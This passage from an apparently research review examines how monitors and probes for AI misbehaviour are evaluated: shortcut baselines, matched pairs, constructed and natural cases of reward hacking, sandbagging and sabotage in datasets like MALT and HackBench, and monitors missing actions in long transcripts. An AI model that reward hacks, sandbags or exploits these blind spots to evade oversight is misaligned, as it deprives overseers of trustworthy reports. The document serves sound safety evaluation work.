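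Suppose someone could sort photographs of two mosquito species perfectly with one line of code. The code would probably be detecting the file format, with one species' photographs saved as JPEGs and the other's as GIFs, rather than any difference between the mosquitoes. A sophisticated classifier tested on the same photographs might still be good, but readers would want to see it tested again with all the photographs in one format.

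The third case concerns membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular text. Researchers often don't know exactly what a large model was trained on, so they collect texts that were probably in the training data and others that probably were not. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two groups without using the model at all. On all eight test sets they examined, their blind baselines beat the best published attack. Four of the results are:

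| Test set | False positive rate | Recall of best published attack | Recall of blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Wikipedia set takes its training texts from before 2017 and the others from 2023 or later. Checking the dates in each text gave a recall of 52%, and a classifier using word counts reached 94.7%. The gap for research papers is too small to mean much. The caption set is more instructive for monitors because its makers chose captions to be hard to tell apart. On average they were, but the unusual captions remained easy to separate, and those matter at a low false positive rate. Evaluators who match bad and benign transcripts should therefore test their baselines at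 the false positive rate where the monitor will operate, as well as computing AUROC.

The two machine-learning cases are historical and don't show how well current methods work. In time series, for instance, *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD, a newer benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels and avoids unrealistic patterns such as anomalies that occur only at the end of a series.

### Detectors of malicious requests

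Similar problems affect probes meant to detect malicious user requests rather than model misbehavior. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one set of malicious requests and one set of ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two sets, but caught between 0% and 43% of malicious requests from two other sets.

Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This result alone shows only that the test sets are easy, since the probes might have reached similar scores using something better than word counts.

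GPT-4o rewrote the malicious requests so that they became harmless but kept the same structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17%. They had apparently learned to flag requests phrased in a certain way. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

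The same language models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was safe. Without extra training, three models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harm but that the probes fail to use this ability. The result also means that 98% accuracy on sets like these is unimpressive.

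These probes were trained on only one source of bad examples and one of good ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is a harder test of whether the problem persists, because it used 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Eleven of them contained only one class, so identifying the dataset was enough to label the prompt, and a classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. When every dataset was represented in training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

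An AUROC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so training on many sources seems to help. But at the default threshold, the probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset and only 43% in another. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts caused the drop. Leaving out a dataset can show that a detector transfers badly without showing why.

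### Lie detectors that follow the prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied probes closer to misbehavior monitoring, which try to detect when a model is lying. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count the false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an assistant, though whether role-play is really lying is debatable.

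In the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, every truthful answer followed an ordinary system prompt (the instructions that set up the model's role), and every false answer followed one describing a character. A baseline that used only the system prompt would therefore have an AUROC of 1. Most earlier probes, which seemed to do well, had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

As a control, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". An AUROC near 0 on this test means that a probe almost always ranked wrong answers above correct ones.

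| What the probe's training examples contrast | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements made under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
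| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They acknowledge that its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result with shared prompts is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on the characters.

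Something other than the prompt may have caused some of the drop between the first two columns. A true answer attributed to a flat-earther is also unlikely and disobedient, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience would do badly. The formatting test is even more artificial. It shows what a probe tracks when truth and obedience conflict, but not how often they conflict in actual use.

The researchers also tested for two other confounders: how likely the model was to give an answer, and whether the answer matched a character's private belief. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests, yet its AUROC with shared prompts was only 0.171. Something else must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it. A detector that passes a list of known checks may therefore still fail to detect what it is supposed to.

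### Baselines worth running

An evaluator can run most of the following baselines in an afternoon.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | Nothing | The metric rewards class imbalance |
| Length only | Number of words or tool calls | Bad runs are systematically longer or shorter |
| Keywords | A short list written before seeing the test set | The bad cases are blatant, or their wording is unusual |
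| Bag of words | Word counts, with weights learned from labeled examples | Vocabulary, formatting or source predicts the label |
| Task prompt only | What the agent received before it acted | The choice of tasks predicts the label |
| Small untuned language model | The whole transcript | The cases are easy, so they say little about a better monitor |
| Shuffled labels | The monitor's full pipeline, with labels assigned at random | The evaluation leaks answers or tunes on its test data |

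Unlike the other trivial baselines, the small language model may recognize misbehavior. If it scores well, the test is too easy to demonstrate the value of a larger monitor, but the test does not necessarily have an artifact.

Misbehaving runs may be longer or shorter than benign ones, so the evaluator should use separate data to decide which length counts as suspicious. A bag-of-words classifier needs training and test sets that share no tasks, or it may memorize the vocabulary of each task. When Das and colleagues kept authors from appearing in both the training and test sets, the AUROC of their word-count classifier on one set of books fell from 0.914 to 0.803.

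Labels can also leak through the names of files and test environments. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that game their scores, removes labels, checker output and the names of test fixtures from what the monitors read. It also runs a fixed rule alongside the monitors. That rule closely follows the definition of an attempted exploit, so the paper treats it as a reference point. A rule this close to the label is not a trivial baseline, so its success doesn't expose an artifact in the test set.

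Shuffling the labels tests the evaluation procedure rather than the test set. It breaks any link between the transcripts and the labels, including one through an artifact, so the whole pipeline should produce an AUROC near 0.5. If it does not, the procedure is at fault. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 50 bad and 50 benign transcripts and reports the best result on those same transcripts. With shuffled labels, each prompt's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.058. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 0.61, even though none of them can predict shuffled labels.

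A language model that is only prompted isn't trained on the test set's labels, so it can't learn an arbitrary artifact as a trained classifier can. A high bag-of-words score is therefore more worrying for a probe or a trained classifier than for a prompted monitor. But prompted monitors can respond to superficial features too. Fomin tried several prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents. One caught 93% of the attacks but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in a benchmark of such attacks.

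### Matched pairs

Baselines can show that a test set contains a shortcut, but not whether the monitor uses it. Matched pairs help check whether it does. Each pair contains a bad and a benign transcript that are as similar as possible except for the misbehavior. The evaluator counts how often the monitor scores the bad one higher, with ties counting as half.

Suppose all the sabotage in a test set happens in cloud storage tasks and all the benign transcripts are about editing essays. A monitor that gives every storage task a 4 and every essay task a 2 has a perfect AUROC. If each storage task appears once with sabotage and once without, the same monitor gives both versions the same rating and scores 0.5. The task-prompt baseline also scores exactly 0.5, so running it is a good way to check that the pairs match.

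Some test sets are partly matched. In the one from Storf and colleagues, for example, both honest and sabotaging agents had an ordinary task. This should reduce differences in subject matter, but agents that also have a secret task will probably make more tool calls. An evaluator could give the benign agents a harmless side task of similar length. If the agents have already run, it may be possible to create a benign match for a sabotaging run by editing only the harmful step.

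But editing can create a new artifact. If a language model rewrites the harmful steps and leaves the benign transcripts unchanged, a monitor might learn to recognize the rewriting. The evaluator should have the same model rewrite a harmless step in each benign transcript too. Combining real benign transcripts with constructed bad ones carries a similar risk, since a monitor could separate them by detecting which ones were constructed. Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated benign traffic when they added real traffic, and adjusted their detectors so that no rule depended only on the simulated part.

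A detector sometimes passes a control like this. *Rift* (2026) measures deception from a model's activations. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. On a small Qwen model, the measure still separated all 20 pairs, which rules out prompt length as the explanation there. Other differences between the prompts could still explain the result, and *Rift* warns that a probe's success across subjects may come from a shared template.

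Controls can also show why a change to a monitor improves it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message before applying a probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to label the message "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on datasets the probe had not seen in training. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, and adding an irrelevant fact made almost no difference. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for a classification rather than mentioning malice, although the meaningful labels helped when false alarms had to be rare. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness.

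Matched pairs also make a test set less realistic. A pair may leave out context that a monitor could reasonably use, such as an agent opening files unrelated to its task, or include behavior that a model would rarely produce, like the flat-earther who gives a correct answer. Evaluators should report results on matched pairs alongside results on unedited transcripts.

### When a surface cue is a real signal

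A simple cue can be a real sign of misbehavior rather than an artifact of the test set. Sabotage usually takes extra steps, so sabotaged runs may be longer in real use too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The paper attributes this to distinctive words such as slurs. Slurs are a large part of what makes language toxic, so a toxicity detector should use them.

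You can find out whether a cue is useful by testing it on data that someone else collected by a different method. Research on human deception suggests that cues may fail this test. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for statements and labeled an argument deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. Commonly cited signs of lying had almost no correlation with these labels, and the signs that predicted deception in older datasets differed from one dataset to another. Some language models and classifiers that did well on the older datasets performed near chance on the new ones. People arguing for a statement in a study have little at stake, so the results might not apply to serious lies, let alone to AI agents.

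The most valuable new source of test data for a monitor is a set of natural cases, even a small one. If the set had 52 bad cases, like Anthropic's set of real overeager actions, and plenty of benign ones, a length baseline with no real signal would have an AUROC of 0.5, with a 95% margin of about ±0.08. That is precise enough to tell whether a length cue that gave 0.9 on constructed cases has mostly disappeared on natural ones. If length still predicts misbehavior, a company should use it, perhaps as a first stage of monitoring that takes little compute.

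Even when a cue is real, a company considering a more expensive monitor needs to know how much that monitor improves on a simple baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-frequency baseline for sentiment analysis reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a method using the model's activations reached 0.97. The gain was much smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which tested probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A word-frequency classifier reached between 0.84 and 0.97, and the probes improved on it by only 0.01 to 0.08.

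The difference in overall scores can hide a monitor's main contribution. Suppose a keyword list catches 70 of 100 bad transcripts, and two monitors each catch 80 at the same false positive rate. The numbers are invented:

| | Caught among the 70 the keywords catch | Caught among the 30 the keywords miss | Total caught | Caught by monitor or keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor C | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
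| Monitor D | 55 | 25 | 80 | 95 |

Both monitors improve on the keyword list by 10 percentage points, but Monitor D catches 83% of the cases that the keywords miss, compared with 33% for Monitor C. Running Monitor D alongside the keyword list would catch 95 of the 100 cases, but would also raise more false alarms than either alone. Evaluators should therefore report recall on the cases that the best trivial baseline misses, as well as overall recall. A company can already catch the blatant cases cheaply, so a more expensive monitor is worth paying for only if it catches enough of the others.

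## Experiments that test monitors on constructed cases

A test set can pass every check for artifacts and still contain the wrong kind of misbehavior. If agents in real use mostly cut corners on long programming jobs, a monitor's recall on short transcripts of agents stealing data as instructed may be a poor predictor of how much real misbehavior it would catch. Most published tests still use constructed cases because natural ones are hard to collect.

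*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and the hacks found were of only a few types. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes scanners that search transcripts for faults in the tests that agents take, such as leaked answers. Natural transcripts contained few clear examples of these faults. The researchers used synthetic faults while developing the scanners but kept them out of the reported results. This is probably the best arrangement wherever there are enough natural cases for the final test, but there aren't enough for sabotage and scheming.

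### How construction changes a case

Agents told to misbehave often mention the instruction in their reasoning, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when it instructed agents to sabotage tasks. METR had a second model reword these remarks, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and had it reword the reasoning from benign runs too. This hides the instruction, but the agent still states its plan, which an agent that sabotages a task without being told to might not do. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models followed the sabotage instructions much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so all of METR's instructed cases come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

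Training a model to misbehave avoids the problem of a leftover instruction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded models for hacking coding tests and then measured how many of the hacks each monitor caught. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest successes, which came from models before that training and from the original versions of the tasks. The hacking and honest runs therefore also differ in model version and task, and either difference could help or hurt a monitor. One of the two task sets had only 187 honest runs, so each threshold there depends on three or four false alarms.

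The labels in these experiments can also be unreliable. *hacktrace* (2026) describes an earlier monitor trained on transcripts that were labeled by whether the hacking or control version of a model wrote them. A model trained to hack may not do so every time, so some of the transcripts labeled bad could be honest. The *hacktrace* dataset instead labels what the agent did, and separates trying a shortcut from succeeding with it.

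When a language model writes the whole transcript, the output shown may not be what the commands would really have produced. Editing a real run keeps more of the original setting. To build most of their test set, HackBench, Li and colleagues took transcripts of agents doing machine learning research, had a model insert commands that commit a hack, and updated any later output that the hack would have changed. Two other models audited each result, and people settled disagreements between the two. The evaluator therefore knows exactly which commands are bad. But the agent chose its other commands in a run without the hack, so it never builds on the hack as a hacking agent might.

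It is hard to tell in advance whether a method of constructing cases will make them too easy or too hard to catch. An agent that was instructed to misbehave and states its plan is probably easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted. But a single command inserted into a very long transcript may be harder to find than an unprompted hack that an agent repeats dozens of times.

### Twenty-two monitors on paired cases

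*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of monitors on constructed cases. Its 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a bad and a benign response to the same task. Some responses include the model's reasoning. The samples fall into three categories, ranging from the most explicit misbehavior to the least.

| Category | Samples | Source of the bad responses |
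|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Harmful replies from a collection of human-rated conversations, and insecure versions of ordinary programs |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Answers that were right until the question contained a misleading hint |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Responses to tasks with a built-in loophole, where two experts agreed that the model had exploited it |

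For the second and third categories, Yang and colleagues used a milder method than direct orders. They set up a temptation and kept the cases where a model gave in to it. For sycophancy, they dropped every question that the model already got wrong without the hint, to separate cases where the hint swayed the model from cases where it didn't know the answer. A baseline that sees only the task prompt would show whether the hint gives away the label.

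Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open models, mostly ones costing less than $10 per million output tokens, so the ranking leaves out many of the stronger models. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

This correlation makes the ranking hard to interpret, because a monitor with a low miss rate may be better at recognizing misbehavior or may just flag more of everything. A correlation of −0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in miss rates, so strictness is unlikely to explain all of it. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few models that no other model beat on both measures. The monitors answered only yes or no; scores from 1 to 10 would have let the evaluators compare the remaining models' recall at the same false positive rate.

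The differences between categories are more useful. Monitors missed safety violations least often, and even less often when the prompt asked them to quote evidence, but that prompt also sharply increased false alarms. For sycophancy, they had high miss rates and few false alarms, and asking for evidence barely helped. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's drift toward a hint may be spread across its reasoning, leaving no single passage to quote. Results for specification gaming fell in between and varied widely between monitors. An average over all three categories would hide that many of these monitors detect almost no sycophancy.

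Yang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor trained on easily constructed misbehavior learns to recognize other kinds. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on various parts of a separate collection of 153,581 samples:

- Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. On specification gaming in code, the same monitor missed 86%.
- Training on sycophantic answers gave low miss rates in almost every category, but the false alarm rates were between 64% and 93%. That is not far from flagging everything.
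- Training on the full collection reduced false alarms overall, yet the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

If the researchers had tested the first monitor only on insecure code, they would have reported an almost perfect detector. The result comes from small models (an 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern), and larger ones might generalize better. Still, a monitor's score on the kind of case it was trained on is very weak evidence of how well it will detect any other kind.

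### Natural and prompted cases in MALT

METR's MALT dataset contains both natural and prompted misbehavior, so it looks suitable for testing whether monitors detect both equally well. It has 10,919 transcripts of agents built on 21 models, working on 403 software and research tasks. METR used it to test monitors for two behaviors, reward hacking and sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for instance by making mistakes or refusing on a pretext. Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10.

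| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 103, all natural | 1,505 prompted, plus a few dozen natural ones with milder labels |
| Best AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Best recall at a 5% false positive rate | 87% | 78% |
| Effect of hiding the agent's reasoning | Little difference | Worse detection |

The monitors did better on the natural cases, the opposite of what we would expect if prompted cases were unrealistically blatant. But the columns differ in behavior as well as source. That alone could explain the difference in scores, because a reward hack has to appear somewhere in the submitted code, while an agent that holds back may produce nothing more suspicious than a wrong answer.

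The natural cases may also be easier than average because of how METR found them. It looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification before people reviewed the results. A search like this is more likely to miss subtle hacks, and hacks that nobody found cannot count against a monitor. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR discovered by other means a few obvious hacks that its monitors had missed. HackBench has a similar problem because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol both to find candidates for its 41 natural cases and as one of the monitors they tested. This may give the model an advantage, since the set has no natural hacks that it overlooked in the search.

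One label in MALT does cover both natural and prompted transcripts. It marks cases where the agent reasons about features of the task that might affect how hard it should try, 15 of them natural and 268 prompted. Fifteen natural cases are too few for a useful comparison. If a monitor caught 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 52% to 96%.

A proper comparison needs natural and prompted cases of the same behavior, preferably from the same agents on the same tasks. An evaluator would need about 100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 75%. METR has 103 natural reward hacks, but found that prompting models to hack did not work very well. For sandbagging, it has plenty of prompted cases but found no natural examples of the most serious forms.

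MALT's summary of its transcripts also shows that the labels may be confounded with the agent's identity. Every prompted transcript comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 benign transcripts that people reviewed come from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier trained on this data could separate most of the sandbagging from the benign runs by recognizing the model's writing style. Prompted monitors are less exposed to this problem, and telling them which model had produced a transcript made no difference to their sandbagging scores. Probes and classifiers trained on MALT should be compared with a baseline that predicts the label from the agent's identity alone.

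Results also depend on the choice of benign transcripts. METR's main results exclude transcripts labeled with other kinds of misbehavior, so a monitor for reward hacking only had to distinguish hacks from clean runs. When METR included those transcripts, monitors performed worse, especially at detecting reward hacking, because they often flagged sandbagging as hacking and vice versa. Such flags may be useful to a company that wants to review anything suspicious, but they are errors if the company is counting hacks.

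METR itself does not think strong performance on MALT is necessary or sufficient for detecting real risks. The 87% figure is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 92% if it was calculated from all 103 hacks.

### Developing monitors on synthetic transcripts

If natural cases are too rare for testing monitors, they are also too rare for developing them. Storf and colleagues asked whether developers can use only synthetic transcripts to choose a monitor for scheming, and whether that monitor then works on agents that run real commands.

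One study used a written definition of scheming to generate 1,000 transcripts with each of two methods, half of them showing scheming. In STRIDE, one model writes a complete transcript in a single response, a second model judges how realistic it looks, and the process repeats. In Gloom, one model plays an agent with an additional misaligned goal while another simulates the replies of its tools. Neither method runs real commands.

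Generated transcripts need checking, since a model may fail to write the sabotage it was supposed to. But a filter that looks for sabotage is itself a monitor. It would discard the cases it could not recognize, making any monitor with the same weaknesses look better than it is. Storf and colleagues avoid most of this problem by telling the filter what the intended sabotage was, so that it only has to confirm it. Using one model both to write the cases and to judge them raises a related worry. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) used Gemma 4 for both, so it repeated its core tests with eight other models to see whether the results depended on that choice.

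Storf and colleagues developed monitors mainly by trying 15 prompts with each of three language models on the synthetic transcripts and picking the best combinations. They then ran the chosen monitors on 7,500 held-out transcripts from five environments in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with real software in sandboxes. The monitor chosen on STRIDE reached a partial AUROC of 0.866, and the one chosen on Gloom reached 0.853. This means they caught about 86% of the bad transcripts on average over false positive rates from 0 to 20%.

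Refining the prompts further, by hand or with automated optimizers, left performance on the held-out transcripts about the same or made it worse. The one exception was refining by hand on STRIDE, which gave a significant gain. Some of the changes apparently exploited quirks of the synthetic data.

The monitors' remaining errors don't seem to come mainly from differences between the synthetic transcripts and the sandbox transcripts used in the test. The researchers checked this by developing another monitor on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test's own environments. It scored 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data. This doesn't show that synthetic data is better, because the researchers searched less thoroughly for this monitor and covered only some of the environments.

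This is good evidence that developers can select a useful monitor without real examples, but it shows transfer only between two kinds of constructed case. The agents in the test ran real commands, but they misbehaved because they were told to, and the researchers chose clearly malicious tasks. An agent that schemed on its own might pick less obvious actions. The test also has only 3,750 benign transcripts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 0.08%.

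### Transcript length as a test variable

Agents now work on tasks that take hours, and coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English). The transcripts in most test sets are far shorter.

| Test set | Length of transcripts |
|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench | Mostly tens to several thousand tokens |
| STRIDE | Median of about 4,500 tokens |
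| Gloom | Median of about 21,800 tokens |
| Storf and colleagues' held-out set | About 89% within 24,000 tokens |
| HackBench | Median of about 1.06 million characters, or very roughly 270,000 tokens |

Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, measured how transcript length affects monitors. They took transcripts containing a dangerous action from MonitorBench, an existing test set, and added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding activity to the start of each. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions between 2 and 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. With an increase of that size, a monitor that missed 2% of short cases would miss between 4% and 60% of long ones. In a second experiment, they inserted a single blatant dangerous action into a long benign transcript, and all three models sometimes missed it.

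There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. First, the added material came from unrelated sessions, and a single long job might be easier for a monitor to follow. Second, the monitors answered only yes or no, and Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts but did not measure the rate precisely. If a monitor became less likely to flag anything as transcripts grew, it would miss more cases, but a lower threshold might recover them.

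Lowering the threshold will not always be enough. *Paranoid Monitors* tested monitors on lengthened transcripts of one task, a bank transfer. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones, and in that case lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms. The two experiments found different errors, misses and false suspicion, so evaluators should measure both at each transcript length.

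Some of the loss seems avoidable. In Martin and Roger's tests, monitors caught more when they checked a run at several points, and more reasoning usually helped. Repeating reminders of the task throughout the transcript helped with blatant actions but did little in one of the harder tests. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on blatant inserted actions greatly improved its detection of similar ones but did not significantly improve its detection on the MonitorBench cases. Yang and colleagues also found that the benefits of training were narrow.

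HackBench shows that newer models still have trouble with long transcripts. A typical transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack, and the monitor must identify the bad commands. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it identified were bad, with an F1 of 0.65. GLM-5.2 came last with an F1 of 0.32. Identifying the right command is harder than flagging a transcript, so these figures are not comparable with the recall figures from MALT. All 169 transcripts in HackBench contain a hack, so it can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent.

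A test set of short transcripts is therefore likely to overstate recall for agents that do long jobs. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the same bad cases at several lengths and reporting recall for each. The benign transcripts need to have the same range of lengths, or length alone could distinguish them from the bad ones. The bad action should also appear at different places in the transcript, since Martin and Roger found that its position affects recall.

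### From a test set to a deployment

Length is only one of the choices that affect a measured miss rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the test cases were produced. Rates that far apart would lead to very different decisions about whether to deploy an agent. Averaging the results would not resolve the difference, because the average would depend on how many cases of each type the evaluator happened to make.

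The same difficulty appears with any mixture of cases. A monitor's overall miss rate is its miss rate on each kind of misbehavior, weighted by how common that kind is among all the misbehavior that occurs. Here are two invented monitors with the same false positive rate:

| Kind of case | Monitor E misses | Monitor F misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open sabotage, short transcript | 2% | 5% |
| Cutting corners, short transcript | 10% | 15% |
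| Either, very long transcript | 50% | 30% |
| Overall, if the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Overall, if the shares are 10%, 30% and 60% | 33% | 23% |

Monitor E is slightly better with the first set of shares and much worse with the second. An evaluator who reports only one overall figure has chosen the shares, perhaps without noticing. Reporting the rows separately avoids this, and if one monitor misses a smaller fraction of every kind, it is better whatever the shares are. Constructed cases suit this comparison because evaluators can make enough of each kind to measure the rows accurately.

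These experiments are also good for finding monitors' blind spots. Yang and colleagues' results on sycophancy give a developer a reason to add another check for it, though they don't measure how often agents are sycophantic in use. A monitor's success on constructed cases is less informative. If it catches every constructed case of sabotage, it may be good at recognizing sabotage, or the cases may be easier to catch than real ones, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias.

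Evaluators could turn these results into a miss rate for deployment only if they knew the true share of each kind of misbehavior and had thought of every kind that occurs. Running monitors on records of real incidents, as Anthropic has done, can reveal kinds that evaluators overlooked, but only among incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose a monitor misses a fraction m of the misbehavior of the tested kinds, weighted by their true shares, and a fraction u of all misbehavior is of other kinds. The overall miss rate could then be anywhere from (1 − u)m, if the monitor catches all of the untested misbehavior, to (1 − u)m + u, if it catches none. If m is 10% and u is 30%, the range is 7% to 37%. Testing thousands more cases of the same kinds would make the estimate of m more precise, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide.

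## Whether cases labeled deceptive are deceptive

All these measurements assume that the evaluator has labeled the test cases correctly. Evaluators can usually do this for harmful actions, because the transcript shows whether an agent deleted a file or inserted a backdoor. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. A model that reports that all tests passed when two failed may be lying, but it may also have misread the output or learned to end every report that way.

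In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labeled examples needed to show that a deception detector works. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They count a model as believing something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior.

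Observers can often infer what an animal believes from its behavior, because its goals (such as finding food or escaping predators) are fairly clear. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also only makes statements, so observers have no other behavior to help them tell which of two contradictory statements it believes.

### Strategic deception and conditioned responses

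Smith and colleagues adapt a framework from research on animals:

| Level | What produces the deception | Animal or human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A fixed feature of the deceiver | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator trained to fool a classifier |
| Conditioned | An innate or learned response to a cue | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly if the user is named Alice |
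| Complex | The expected effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player bluffs | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

Only complex deception is strategic, while simpler forms can be conditioned responses. A detector that catches one might miss the other, since the two may have little in common inside the model. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change what the audience believes and see whether the behavior changes. For example, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests habit rather than a plan to mislead.

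*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar point with a program that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the program trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits the trade. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone.

Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports: denying a trade that happened, which protects the profit, and confessing to a trade that didn't happen, which gains nothing. If a model favors a false report mainly when it protects the profit, the profit probably influences its choice. This kind of test can give either result. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behavior without the supposed mechanism, but also found that changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference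 for a misleading answer.

### Role-play and intent

To get models to deceive, researchers often put them in a fictional situation that calls for it. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience either.

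To test how realistic these scenarios seem to models, they showed several Google models the system prompts and asked whether each was likely to occur in deployment. Real prompts from software developers served as a control. Every model except Gemma 3 27B rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts.

A yes-or-no question about realism could itself make a model suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each prompt. It very often named AI safety or machine learning researchers for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is good evidence that the model can recognize the scenarios as artificial, but weaker evidence that it treats them as fiction when nobody has asked.

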